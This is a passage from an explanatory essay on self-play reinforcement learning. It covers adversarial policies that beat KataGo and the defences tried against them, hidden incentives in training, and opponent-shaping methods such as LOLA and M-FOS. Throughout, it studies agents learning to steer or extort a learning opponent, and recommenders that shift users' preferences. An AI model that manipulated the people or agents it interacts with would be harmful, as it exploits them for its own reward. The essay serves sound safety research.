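People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. The attack also worked against Leela Zero, another Go program that learned through self-play, running at 100,000 visits per move. The adversary itself did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The weakness therefore seems common to several programs, while the adversary's exact way of exploiting it depends on KataGo.

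### Three defences

David Wu, KataGo's developer, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games without search and in all 50 games with 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

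In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence in two later networks, as well as two defences of their own, by training new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | KataGo's (or its replacement's) visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice from cyclic positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% ("gift" attack) |
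| Same network | 4,096 | 65% (cyclic) |
| Practice from cyclic positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% (cyclic) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% (cyclic) |
| Same network, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% (cyclic) |
| A vision transformer in place of KataGo's network | 65,536 | 78% (cyclic) |

In the new "gift" attack, the adversary gets KataGo to give up two stones for nothing. KataGo then can't take a stone back, because the "superko" rule forbids a move that would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. Wu added positions from this attack and from the latest cyclic one to KataGo's training in February 2024. The May 2024 network, the newest that Tseng and colleagues tested, still lost more than half its games to a new cyclic adversary at 65,536 visits.

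Their second defence alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary, over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, which it played in 18% of its training games. The team then froze KataGo and trained the adversary further. By the end, KataGo beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds but still lost to new ones. One new adversary, which had used less than 5% as much compute as the defended KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make a low-compute attack much less effective when KataGo searched deeply.

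The adversaries' play influenced what KataGo learned during this arms race. But no adversary could gain from that influence, because each was frozen while KataGo trained, and its own training rewarded it only for beating the current copy of KataGo. The experiment therefore gives no evidence on whether an agent would steer KataGo's learning if it were rewarded for doing so.

The third defence tested whether the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from points that lie close together. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large loops. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* reports that letting each layer cover a wider area didn't help, although that network had learned from old KataGo games. Tseng and colleagues instead built a Go program around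 a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it only on its own self-play games. It reached roughly the level of top humans but still lost to cyclic attacks. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Convolution is therefore probably not the cause, though a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

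### Attacks in other games

Newer experiments have found similar weaknesses in games with other structures. For example, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems* (2025) attacks its victims through neutral third parties. When the researchers retrained the victims against three frozen adversaries, training didn't converge and the victims also got worse at their normal task.

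Blind spots are harder to measure in a cooperative game, because an adversary can reduce the shared reward just by refusing to play. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes adversaries that reduced every victim's reward to zero by collecting no coins, which reveals nothing about the victims. The paper's method is designed to find adversaries that don't sabotage themselves. In one game, a frozen policy that earned 240 with a copy of itself earned 4.6 with an adversary found this way.

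An attacker can also apply the idea behind the adversarial Go search to a generative model that predicts the moves of a game. In one attack from *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026), the attacker checks how likely the model is to answer each legal move with an illegal one, then plays the move that makes an illegal answer most likely.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

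Exploitability measures how badly a player does against its worst possible opponent. It is the average result that opponent gets, minus the value of the game, which is 0 by symmetry when two Go programs take Black equally often. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an opponent that wins 95.7% of its games averages 0.957 − 0.043 = 0.914, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least about 0.91, out of a possible 1.

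Mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of self-play, such as fictitious play with perfect best replies, can bring exploitability down to zero. But a real program improves mainly on the positions that its own games reach. Suppose a Go policy misjudges a type of position that arises in one self-play game in 10,000, and each time the error turns a win into a loss. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, correcting the error would raise the policy's average score by only 0.0002, which would be hard to notice among everything else that changes in training. But an adversary that wins 95% of its games by forcing this type of position, and loses the rest, would average 0.9.

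Wu gives much the same explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work on defences. Self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups reasonably well, but it rarely produces loops, and what the network learns about ordinary fights doesn't carry over to loops well enough. There are also an enormous number of different cyclic fights. An adversary settles on the first flaw that works, so training KataGo against it leaves most of the flaws in place. Wu thinks the gift attack works differently. The shape it uses is fairly common in real games, but the superko rule almost never matters there, and the network's predictions stay the same when the rule changes.

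A copy of KataGo is also unlikely to expose the flaw, because its network misjudges the loop in the same way and would miss the chance to attack it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing a single opponent with the same strength and reasoning discourages exploration. They haven't tested this directly, since both KataGo and their transformer learned through self-play, and they acknowledge that the flaw could come from deep learning more generally.

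Beating every opponent met in training would be enough if strength were transitive, meaning that a player who beats a second player also beats everyone the second player beats. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, isn't transitive. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which would make self-play safer at KataGo's level. The adversary that beats KataGo isn't a strong player, so strength might still be transitive among strong players, but KataGo would remain vulnerable to weaker ones.

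Training against past versions of an opponent doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked had trained against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, as AlphaGo did. This can't prepare a runner for a blocker that lies down if no earlier blocker did.

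## Why changing the opponent can pay, and when training finds out

Unlike the frozen KataGo and the frozen robots, an opponent that keeps learning can pick up new mistakes from an agent's play. The argument that self-play could lead an agent to teach such mistakes has four premises:

1. The agent's reward depends on the opponent's policy.
2. The opponent's policy depends on games that the agent influenced.
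3. Some ways of influencing it raise the agent's reward without making the agent a better player.
4. The training procedure credits the agent's earlier actions with the later gain.

If all four premises are true, a procedure that raises reward will also tend to produce manipulation, even if the agent doesn't plan it. The premise about credit is the hardest to satisfy, but the others can fail too.

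### What a worse opponent is worth

An agent usually gets a higher reward against a worse opponent, but not when one network plays both sides. In that case, anything that makes the opponent worse makes the agent worse by the same amount, so the average reward stays at zero.

An opponent may also learn from so many other games that one agent barely affects it. AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions from the most recent 500,000 games, and 20 deliberately lost games would make up 0.004% of those. An agent that is one of many training partners similarly has little influence on what its opponent learns. But if two networks train only against each other, each takes part in every game the other learns from.

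Even with that much influence, the agent may not gain overall. As the opponent trains, each game it loses through a bad habit makes the habit less likely, and the agent usually has to lose some games on purpose to instil the habit. In Ahmadi and colleagues' game with actions A and B, the agent can keep its advantage forever, averaging 5 a round instead of 1, but that game isn't zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the possible gain depends on how the opponent learns, and theorems on repeated games bound it.

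### Losing 20 games to win 80

Suppose an agent and a co-trained opponent are equally strong and play 100 games of Go. If the agent plays normally, it wins about 50. Now suppose it instead spends the first 20 games teaching the opponent to run from ladders, losing all 20, and then exploits that habit to win the other 80. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the agent's total is 60, compared with about 0 for normal play.

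These numbers are favorable to the plan. If the habit raised the agent's win rate only to 60%, the agent would win 48 of the last 80 games, fewer than the 50 wins it would expect from playing all 100 games normally. The habit must also last more than 20 games for the agent to come out ahead, because throwing 20 games loses it about 10 wins, and each later game in which the habit guarantees a win gains it only half a win on average.

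Suppose the agent learns by AlphaGo's policy gradient and can adjust only its probability of throwing a game. Each thrown game has a result of −1, so its update makes throwing less likely. Each of the 80 wins came from playing to win, so its update makes playing to win more likely. All 100 updates push the agent away from throwing games, even though the whole plan scores 60 more than normal play.

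A learner that treated the 100 games as one long episode would reach the opposite conclusion. It would credit each choice with all the rewards that follow, so the first thrown game would get −20 + 80 = 60 and the twentieth would get −1 + 80 = 79. Many learners fall between these two cases. They multiply a reward that arrives n steps later by γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If one step is one game, throwing the first game is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.97. If one step is one turn and a game lasts 150 turns, the threshold is about 0.9998.

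Even if training credits the agent's actions for results in later games, the agent may still not find the plan. If it throws each game with a probability of 1%, the chance that it throws the first 20 is 1 in 10⁴⁰. It would have to learn the plan gradually, but throwing one or two games might change the opponent too little to affect later results.

A learner is myopic if training credits its actions only with rewards up to some nearby cut-off. For AlphaGo's policy gradient, the cut-off is the end of the current game, so training credits an opening move with that game's result but never with the result of the next game.

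### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and two separate networks

AlphaGo's update for each move used only the result z of the game in which it was played. When Silver and colleagues ran the training a second time, they subtracted the value network's prediction v(s) from z, so a surprising loss changed the policy more than an expected one, and a loss the network fully predicted would hardly change it. But a loss could never reinforce the moves that led to it, because z − v(s) can't be positive when z is −1.

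AlphaGo's current policy later becomes one of its opponents. If the network had a bad habit when the team added it to the pool, it would later play a frozen copy with the same habit and could beat it. The network would then gain from having made an opponent worse, but the earlier games trained it only to win those games, and no update credits them with the later gain.

In AlphaZero, the network learns its moves from a search for the best result in the current game. A deliberate mistake would enter the training data only if the search misjudged it or the program picked it at random for variety. Both sides also use the same weights, so a network that taught its opponent to run from ladders would be teaching itself. Game-by-game credit stops AlphaGo's training from rewarding a thrown game, while in AlphaZero there is also no separate player to benefit from one.

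Other self-play programs use past versions as opponents sooner. OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest weights and 20% against past versions. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), its designers added a new version to the pool every 10 iterations, compared with every 500 for AlphaGo. Whenever the current agent beat a past version, they also lowered that version's score, so the agent met it less often. The agent's results therefore helped determine both which opponents it met and how they played.

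Two separately trained networks have less protection against manipulation. *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (2020), for example, trains an attacker and a defender of a computer system at the same time. The attacker doesn't share the defender's weights, so if the defender learns a bad habit, the attacker can gain without getting any worse. The pool of past opponents in this design weakens each side's influence on the other, but a simpler design might not have such a pool.

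For such a pair, the main obstacle is that credit stops at the end of the game. A designer can remove this obstacle without changing the reward, for example by counting a match of 100 games as one episode or by adding a second training process that compares agents over many games. Some researchers deliberately build agents that influence an opponent's learning, but it is more worrying when a designer removes the obstacle by accident.

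### Present, hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether changing the training algorithm can have this effect while the reward stays the same. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. Their main example is a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing users so that they are easier to predict.

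Such a shift can be harmless or even the purpose of a system. A device that warns drivers of collisions makes collisions rarer, as its designers intended, so new driving data differ from the data it learned from.

The paper distinguishes four terms that people often confuse. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to perform the behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

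In the 100-game example, the agent has an incentive to throw games because doing so raises its total. Crediting each game separately hides this incentive. Crediting the agent across all 100 games would reveal it, but the agent might still not pursue it if training ended before it happened to throw enough games in a row. Machine-learning researchers routinely hide incentives. For example, a classifier would score higher if it memorised the answers to its test, so they keep the test out of its training data.

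Hiding an incentive to change an opponent doesn't give the agent an incentive to leave the opponent alone. A myopic agent still affects what its opponent learns, and some of those effects may happen to be bad for the opponent. When the other party is a person, Krueger and colleagues prefer this to forbidding all influence, since people should be free to change their minds after hearing a good argument.

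It is hard to tell from a complicated experiment whether an incentive is hidden, because an agent that never manipulates its opponent may have been too weak to learn how. The paper therefore uses very small problems, called unit tests, in which a learner that could find the incentive almost certainly would.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate. In the unit test for reinforcement learning, the agent plays against its own previous action. Its rewards are:

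| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Agent cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating costs the agent 1/2 now and gains it 1 in the next round. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 a round, while one that always defects earns −1/2. Cooperation here resembles throwing a game, since the agent pays now for an easier position later. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, which tells the agent to care only about the current reward, so the correct behaviour is to defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test. (With a discount factor above 1/2, cooperating would be worth its cost.)

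The agent can't see its previous action. Its whole policy is a single number θ, which a sigmoid function converts into the probability p of defecting. It learns by REINFORCE, the same kind of policy gradient that AlphaGo used. If R(D) and R(C) are the rewards for defecting and cooperating this round, the average change in θ is proportional to

p(1 − p) · [R(D) − R(C)] = p(1 − p) / 2

Having cooperated last round adds 1 to both rewards, so it doesn't change the difference between them. The update therefore pushes the agent towards defection in every round. In the experiments, agents trained only with REINFORCE almost never learned to cooperate.

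In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith considers a similar agent that each day either takes 1 for itself or leaves 10 for the next day's agent. He expects a policy gradient to learn to take the 1, but wonders whether a day that begins with a gift might reinforce the policy that produced the gift, because the reward is higher than expected. The calculation above suggests that it wouldn't on average. The higher reward reinforces whichever action the agent takes that day, but for a given policy, that action doesn't depend on whether the day began with a gift, so the extra reinforcement cancels out between the two actions.

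The other unit test is for supervised learning. A program predicts two random numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average 0, so 0 is the best prediction for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step instead of varying around it. The program can make its next task easier by accepting an extra squared error of at least 0.25 now. Ordinary gradient descent also passed this test.

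### What happens when training compares whole agents

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training. In the inner loop, many agents learned in parallel by the same myopic rule as before. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaced the worst-performing 20% with copies of agents from the best-performing 20%, including their weights, and randomly changed settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same, but large populations often failed both tests.

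The outer loop scored each agent by its reward in the last round of an interval. An agent that had cooperated throughout earned 0 in that round, and one that had defected throughout earned −1/2, so the outer loop copied the cooperator. The inner loop kept training every agent towards defection, but the copying could outweigh this. Failures were more common with short intervals, because the outer loop ran more often, and with large populations, which were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent to copy.

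Population-based training sometimes failed even when the interval was a single round, which meant the outer loop never added up rewards over time. One of the paper's examples helps explain why. Suppose five agents always cooperate and earn 0 each, and then one switches to always defecting. It earns 1/2 in its first round, so the outer loop copies it over a cooperator. In the next round the copy earns 1/2, but the original defector now follows its own defection and earns −1/2. If we work out the round after that, both defectors earn −1/2 and the outer loop starts replacing them with cooperators. Each comparison covers only one round, but an agent's reward in that round depends partly on what it did before.

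The team used control experiments to separate the two explanations. In one, they replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised total reward over the last few rounds. Agents failed when the total covered more than one round and passed when it covered only one. This suggests that optimising over a longer period is enough to reveal the incentive, whatever the outer algorithm is. The other control tested whether the link between an agent's present and past actions could have the same effect without an outer loop.

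### How a myopic Q-learner came to cooperate

This control used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q of the reward for each action. Here each estimate was the average of the rewards the agent had received for that action. The agent chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise picked the action with the higher estimate. The discount factor was again 0.

If the agent were equally likely to have defected or cooperated in the previous round, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would learn to defect. But the agent tends to repeat its actions, so most defections follow a defection and earn −1/2, and most cooperations follow a cooperation and earn 0. Its reward estimates for the two actions can then stay close together. When the estimate for defecting rises slightly above the one for cooperating, the agent defects several times in a row, earns −1/2 for each repeat, and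 goes back to cooperating.

In three of the five runs in the paper's main text, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. This failure was less common across all 30 runs, where only 10 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. Even this required a special start, in which the team gave each agent one invented memory of defecting after a defection and earning −1/2, and made the first round follow a cooperation. Without this kind of start, every agent learned to defect. In some runs that lasted 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, the agents still cooperated, although nobody has proved that they would do so forever.

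So the result shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it doesn't show that ordinary Q-learning often finds such incentives. The result also depends on the agent being unable to see its previous action. If the agent kept separate estimates for rounds after it cooperated and rounds after it defected, defecting would have the higher average reward in both.

A later paper, *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), proves that, under certain conditions, two Q-learners in self-play move from always defecting to Pavlov, a strategy that keeps an action after a good result and switches after a bad one. Two Pavlov players end up cooperating. The paper also finds similar behaviour in deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks. These learners take future rounds into account, so their cooperation doesn't violate a myopic design.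 The result is evidence that self-play can lead agents to raise their joint reward without being instructed to, although Go has no joint reward to raise.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit of an agent's cooperation then goes to the next agent to arrive. The outer loop compares agents with each other, so cooperating lowers an agent's standing and raises its successor's, and cooperation stops spreading. If there are more copies than steps between the outer loop's comparisons, no agent returns to a copy in time to benefit from what it did there.

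In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of agents without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten agents with an interval of one round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. All the Q-learners passed with context swapping.

It failed in a larger simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in any topic the recommender put at the top of their page, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Each recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. The team compared ordinary training with population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps, in 20 trials with groups of 20 recommenders.

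Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift earlier and further and the mix of user types change faster. In most runs, a single type made up nearly all the users after a few hundred steps. Better accuracy alone doesn't seem to explain this, because when the team compared recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training still caused more change if that accuracy was above 60%. Below 60%, it caused less change than ordinary training. The team concluded that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the revealed incentive.

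The simulated users are designed to change, so the simulation can't measure how much real recommenders change people. The extra change appeared reliably only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users could change faster than their interests.

Context swapping had no clear effect on how much the users changed when training was population-based, and mainly made learning harder when it was not. All the copies started with the same users, but the groups soon diverged, so a recommender that had learned to serve one group was moved to another with different interests. Self-play could have the same problem. Rotating an agent among opponents would give it less reason to put effort into changing any one of them, but a strategy that suits one opponent may be wrong for the next if they have learned to play very differently.

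*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tested another approach in the same simulation. Its method removes the recommender's incentive to control users' preferences by leaving reward gained through changes in those preferences out of the objective. By the end of training, preferences had changed less than they did without the method. The share of loyal users changed at about the same rate, as intended, because the method didn't target it. The extra computation lengthened training by less than 15%. A designer using this approach has to know in advance which kind of influence to exclude, and in a game it is hard to separate an opponent's bad habits from everything else it learns.

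### Game players trained in populations

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind used population-based training to teach 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent had its own policy and learned from games with teammates and opponents drawn from the population.

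Within a game, each agent learned from its own internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. The outer loop adjusted those rewards and the learning settings so that agents would win more matches, and it replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones. The setup therefore had everything the four premises require. The opponents kept learning, one agent could gain from another's mistakes, and the outer loop selected between agents over many games.

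A large population probably made manipulation a bad strategy, though. To simplify, suppose the 30 agents play one against one with random partners. An agent that deliberately loses 20 games to teach one opponent a bad habit meets that opponent in only about one of its next 29 games. The other 28 agents meet that opponent just as often and benefit from the habit without having lost anything, so the manipulator falls behind most of the agents it competes with for survival. This is much the same effect as context swapping. It would be weaker in the real system, which favoured matches between players of similar skill and so paired some agents more often. With only two or three agents, it would nearly vanish.

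The trained agents also did well against players they had never trained with. They won more often than strong human players, and two professional game testers who practised against a fixed pair of agents for twelve hours won only 25% of their games. An agent that succeeded by weakening its training partners should have done badly in those matches. Jaderberg and colleagues designed the matches to measure strength, so the results can't rule out some manipulation during training, but skill must explain most of what the outer loop selected.

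Carlsmith gives a hypothetical case in which selection could reward a sacrifice more directly. A designer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. An agent that could improve its chances in that game by losing earlier ones would have an advantage. He adds that such outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. Arithmetic supports this, since choosing one agent out of 1,000 supplies only about 10 bits of information, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight after every batch. Weak selection was enough in the prisoner's dilemma because the agents had only one number to get right. Teaching an opponent to misplay ladders, and then exploiting the mistake, would require coordinated changes throughout a large network.

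AlphaGo Zero had weak outer loops as well. One was the 55% test that a new network had to pass to replace the best player. In principle, a best player whose games were poor training data for its successors would keep its place for longer. But selection was weak, because the test compared one lineage with itself and a player that held its place made no extra copies of itself. The designers also tuned a search setting automatically, as Silver and colleagues mention in their account of AlphaZero. Tuning only such settings gives less control over behaviour than population-based training, which copies the weights.

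Researchers who try several training algorithms and keep the one that wins most are also running an outer loop, but Carlsmith thinks this loop is probably too weak to matter much compared with gradient descent.

### Rewards that look further ahead than they seem to

Carlsmith distinguishes what a designer calls an episode, such as one game of chess, from the period over which training actually puts pressure on the agent, and warns against assuming that they match. Even when they do, an agent could learn a goal that extends beyond that period. An agent rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, if both goals lead to the same behaviour in training. A Go network that picks moves for the current position shows no obvious sign of having such goals. The possibility matters more for agents that can reason about their own training.

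The reward itself can also count effects beyond the cut-off. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of a recommender that picks each video by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session. Each choice looks myopic, but the prediction depends on what the user and the recommender will do afterwards. The paper argues that choosing step by step with a predicted long-term measure is equivalent, under mild assumptions, to ordinary reinforcement learning over the longer period. A self-play designer could make the same mistake by rewarding each game according to how many later games the agent is likely to win. Training would still update the agent after every game, but deliberately losing a game could earn a positive reward if it made the opponent easier to beat.

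## Learning rules that steer another agent's learning

Crediting each game separately hides an agent's incentive to change its opponent. Researchers in opponent shaping instead design training that reveals this incentive, usually hoping that selfish agents will come to cooperate. Their experiments also measure how much an agent can change a learning opponent just by playing against it.

### LOLA's extra term

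Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced LOLA, which they believe was the first method of this kind in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Let J₁(θ, φ) be the agent's expected payoff when it has weights θ and the opponent has weights φ, and let J₂(θ, φ) be the opponent's expected payoff. A naive learner changes θ in proportion to ∂J₁/∂θ, as if φ were going to stay the same. LOLA instead assumes that the opponent is a naive learner about to take the step

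Δφ = η · ∂J₂/∂φ

where η is the opponent's step size. The agent then tries to maximise its payoff after that step, J₁(θ, φ + Δφ). For a small step this is approximately

J₁(θ, φ) + Δφ · ∂J₁/∂φ

Substituting the opponent's step and differentiating with respect to θ gives the direction in which LOLA changes the agent's weights:

∂J₁/∂θ + η · (∂J₁/∂φ) · (∂²J₂/∂θ∂φ)

The first term is the naive learner's gradient. The extra term multiplies ∂J₁/∂φ by a second derivative. ∂J₁/∂φ measures how much the agent gains or loses when the opponent's weights change, and the second derivative measures how a change in the agent's weights alters the opponent's next learning step. The product is positive when changing θ would push the opponent's learning in a direction that benefits the agent.

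The full derivative has one more term than this formula, because ∂J₁/∂φ also depends on θ. Foerster and colleagues treat ∂J₁/∂φ as a constant to isolate the agent's influence on what the opponent learns.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) proves that the agent's gradient splits into a direct term and a shaping term for any opponent that smoothly updates an internal state, such as its beliefs about the other player. LOLA is the special case in which the state is the opponent's weights. If the opponent is frozen, the agent can't affect its state, so the shaping term is zero.

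### Matching pennies with one step of foresight

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the opponent gets the opposite. If the agent plays heads with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The value of the game is 0, and each player can guarantee this expected payoff by playing heads with probability 1/2.

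Suppose p is 0.8, q is 0.6 and the opponent's step size is 0.1. The agent averages 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.12 a round. Its plain gradient is 2(2q − 1) = 0.4, so a naive learner would play heads more often to exploit an opponent that favours heads.

But the opponent is also learning. Its gradient is −2(2p − 1) = −1.2, so its next step lowers q from 0.6 to 0.48. If the agent kept p at 0.8, its average payoff would fall to 0.6 · (−0.04) = −0.024.

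LOLA takes this into account. The agent would gain if the opponent played more heads, since ∂J₁/∂q = 2(2p − 1) = 1.2. But raising p pushes the opponent's learning towards tails, since ∂²J₂/∂p∂q = −4. The extra term is therefore 0.1 · 1.2 · (−4) = −0.48, and the total is 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08. The agent lowers p slightly, back towards the equilibrium. (With the term that LOLA leaves out, the extra pull would be −0.96.)

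Over many steps, this determines whether learning is stable. If both players follow the plain gradient with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 8% per step until one of them reaches a probability of 0 or 1. If both use LOLA, the distance shrinks by about 7% per step. Foerster and colleagues found a similar result in a repeated version of the game, where players can respond to the previous round. By the end of training, LOLA agents played the equilibrium strategy with a probability of 98.8%, while naive learners never settled on it.

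This is opponent shaping, but it's hard to call it manipulation. The agent gives up some of its current advantage because pressing it would teach the opponent to retaliate, and nothing in the calculation makes the opponent a worse player.

### Tit-for-tat and head-on crashes

The iterated prisoner's dilemma gives an agent more to gain from influencing its opponent. In Foerster and colleagues' version, each player gets −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

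Two naive learners averaged −1.98, which is close to the score for constant defection. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. LOLA's extra term favours tit-for-tat because answering defection with defection lowers the opponent's reward for defecting. This shifts the opponent's gradient towards cooperation, which benefits the agent.

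When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner averaged −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent, which shaped its opponent's learning, gained more.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) describes several flaws in LOLA. LOLA needs access to the opponent's learning algorithm and payoffs, and it looks only a step or so ahead. It also needs second derivatives, and estimates of these from sampled games are so noisy that learning becomes unstable. Foerster and colleagues had partly addressed the access problem by estimating the opponent's weights from its actions, but this made the agents less cooperative.

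LOLA's assumption of a naive opponent is also false whenever LOLA plays itself. Lu and colleagues found that this can be disastrous in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −100. Against a naive learner, LOLA drove straight, the learner swerved, and LOLA averaged 0.94. When two LOLA agents played, each drove straight as if the other would learn to swerve, and they averaged −85.96.

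### An episode as a single move

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a game, which they call the meta-game. Each step of the meta-game is a full episode of the ordinary game. The state consists of both players' policies, including the opponent's weights. The agent's action is to choose its policy for the next episode, and its reward is what that policy earns. The opponent then updates its weights with its own learning algorithm, which produces the next state.

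An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train an agent for this game without differentiating through the opponent's learning or modelling how the opponent learns. In the matrix games, which have only a few actions and a table of payoffs, training maximises the agent's total reward over 100 episodes. An early sacrifice is therefore credited with all the rewards that follow it, as in the plan of losing 20 games of Go to win 80. M-FOS thus optimises the incentive to make such sacrifices, which AlphaGo's policy gradient does not capture.

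In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, which never scores below −2. In the run that Lu and colleagues illustrate, M-FOS began by playing tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating. It then alternated between defecting and a strategy close to extortion. A player using extortion rewards cooperation just enough to make it the opponent's best reply, but keeps most of the benefit.

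The naive learner lost so much partly because it updated its policy only a small step at a time. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against an opponent that could see its next policy and calculate a best reply to it. M-FOS still extorted that opponent, averaging −0.71. Faster learning therefore doesn't prevent extortion, because cooperating is the best reply to the extortionate strategy.

M-FOS also beat LOLA, −0.73 to −2.09, but this result depended on the training method. The team trained M-FOS with both a genetic algorithm and PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and reported whichever did better. With PPO, M-FOS and LOLA both ended up close to mutual cooperation, at −1.03 and −1.02. In these matrix games, M-FOS could see both players' full policies, but a real opponent would rarely reveal its own.

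Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate, averaging −1.01 each. Each first trained against naive learners, which were gradually replaced by another M-FOS agent.

### Memory within and between episodes

M-FOS uses two policies, one to play the game and another to adjust the first between episodes. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with a single recurrent network called Shaper. The paper distinguishes two kinds of memory. History covers the current episode, and an agent needs it to respond to a defection. Context covers earlier episodes and shows how the opponent has been changing. Shaper keeps its memory from one episode to the next and resets it only when a new opponent arrives.

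In a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs and finite episodes, Shaper averaged −0.1 per round and the naive learner averaged −2.8. These scores are close to the extreme of 0 and −3, where the agent always defects and the learner always cooperates. In the same test, M-FOS averaged −0.6 and the learner averaged −2.3.

Khan and colleagues then made the opponent stop learning after two episodes, so it could no longer be shaped. From that point, an agent should play whatever earns the most against the opponent's final policy. Shaper averaged −0.8 in this test, compared with −1.25 for a version without context. Watching an opponent over several episodes therefore seems to help an agent tell when shaping has stopped being useful.

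In a larger game, Shaper influenced its opponent's learning by controlling what the opponent experienced. The two agents move around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and when they meet, the mix of coins each one holds determines how likely it is to cooperate. Early in a trial, Shaper picked up almost all the coins, especially the defect coins. This left mostly cooperate coins, so the opponent earned its first rewards with those and learned to prefer them. Shaper's average reward per episode was 22.44 and its opponent's was 21.49, compared with 5.56 each for two naive learners that trained together.

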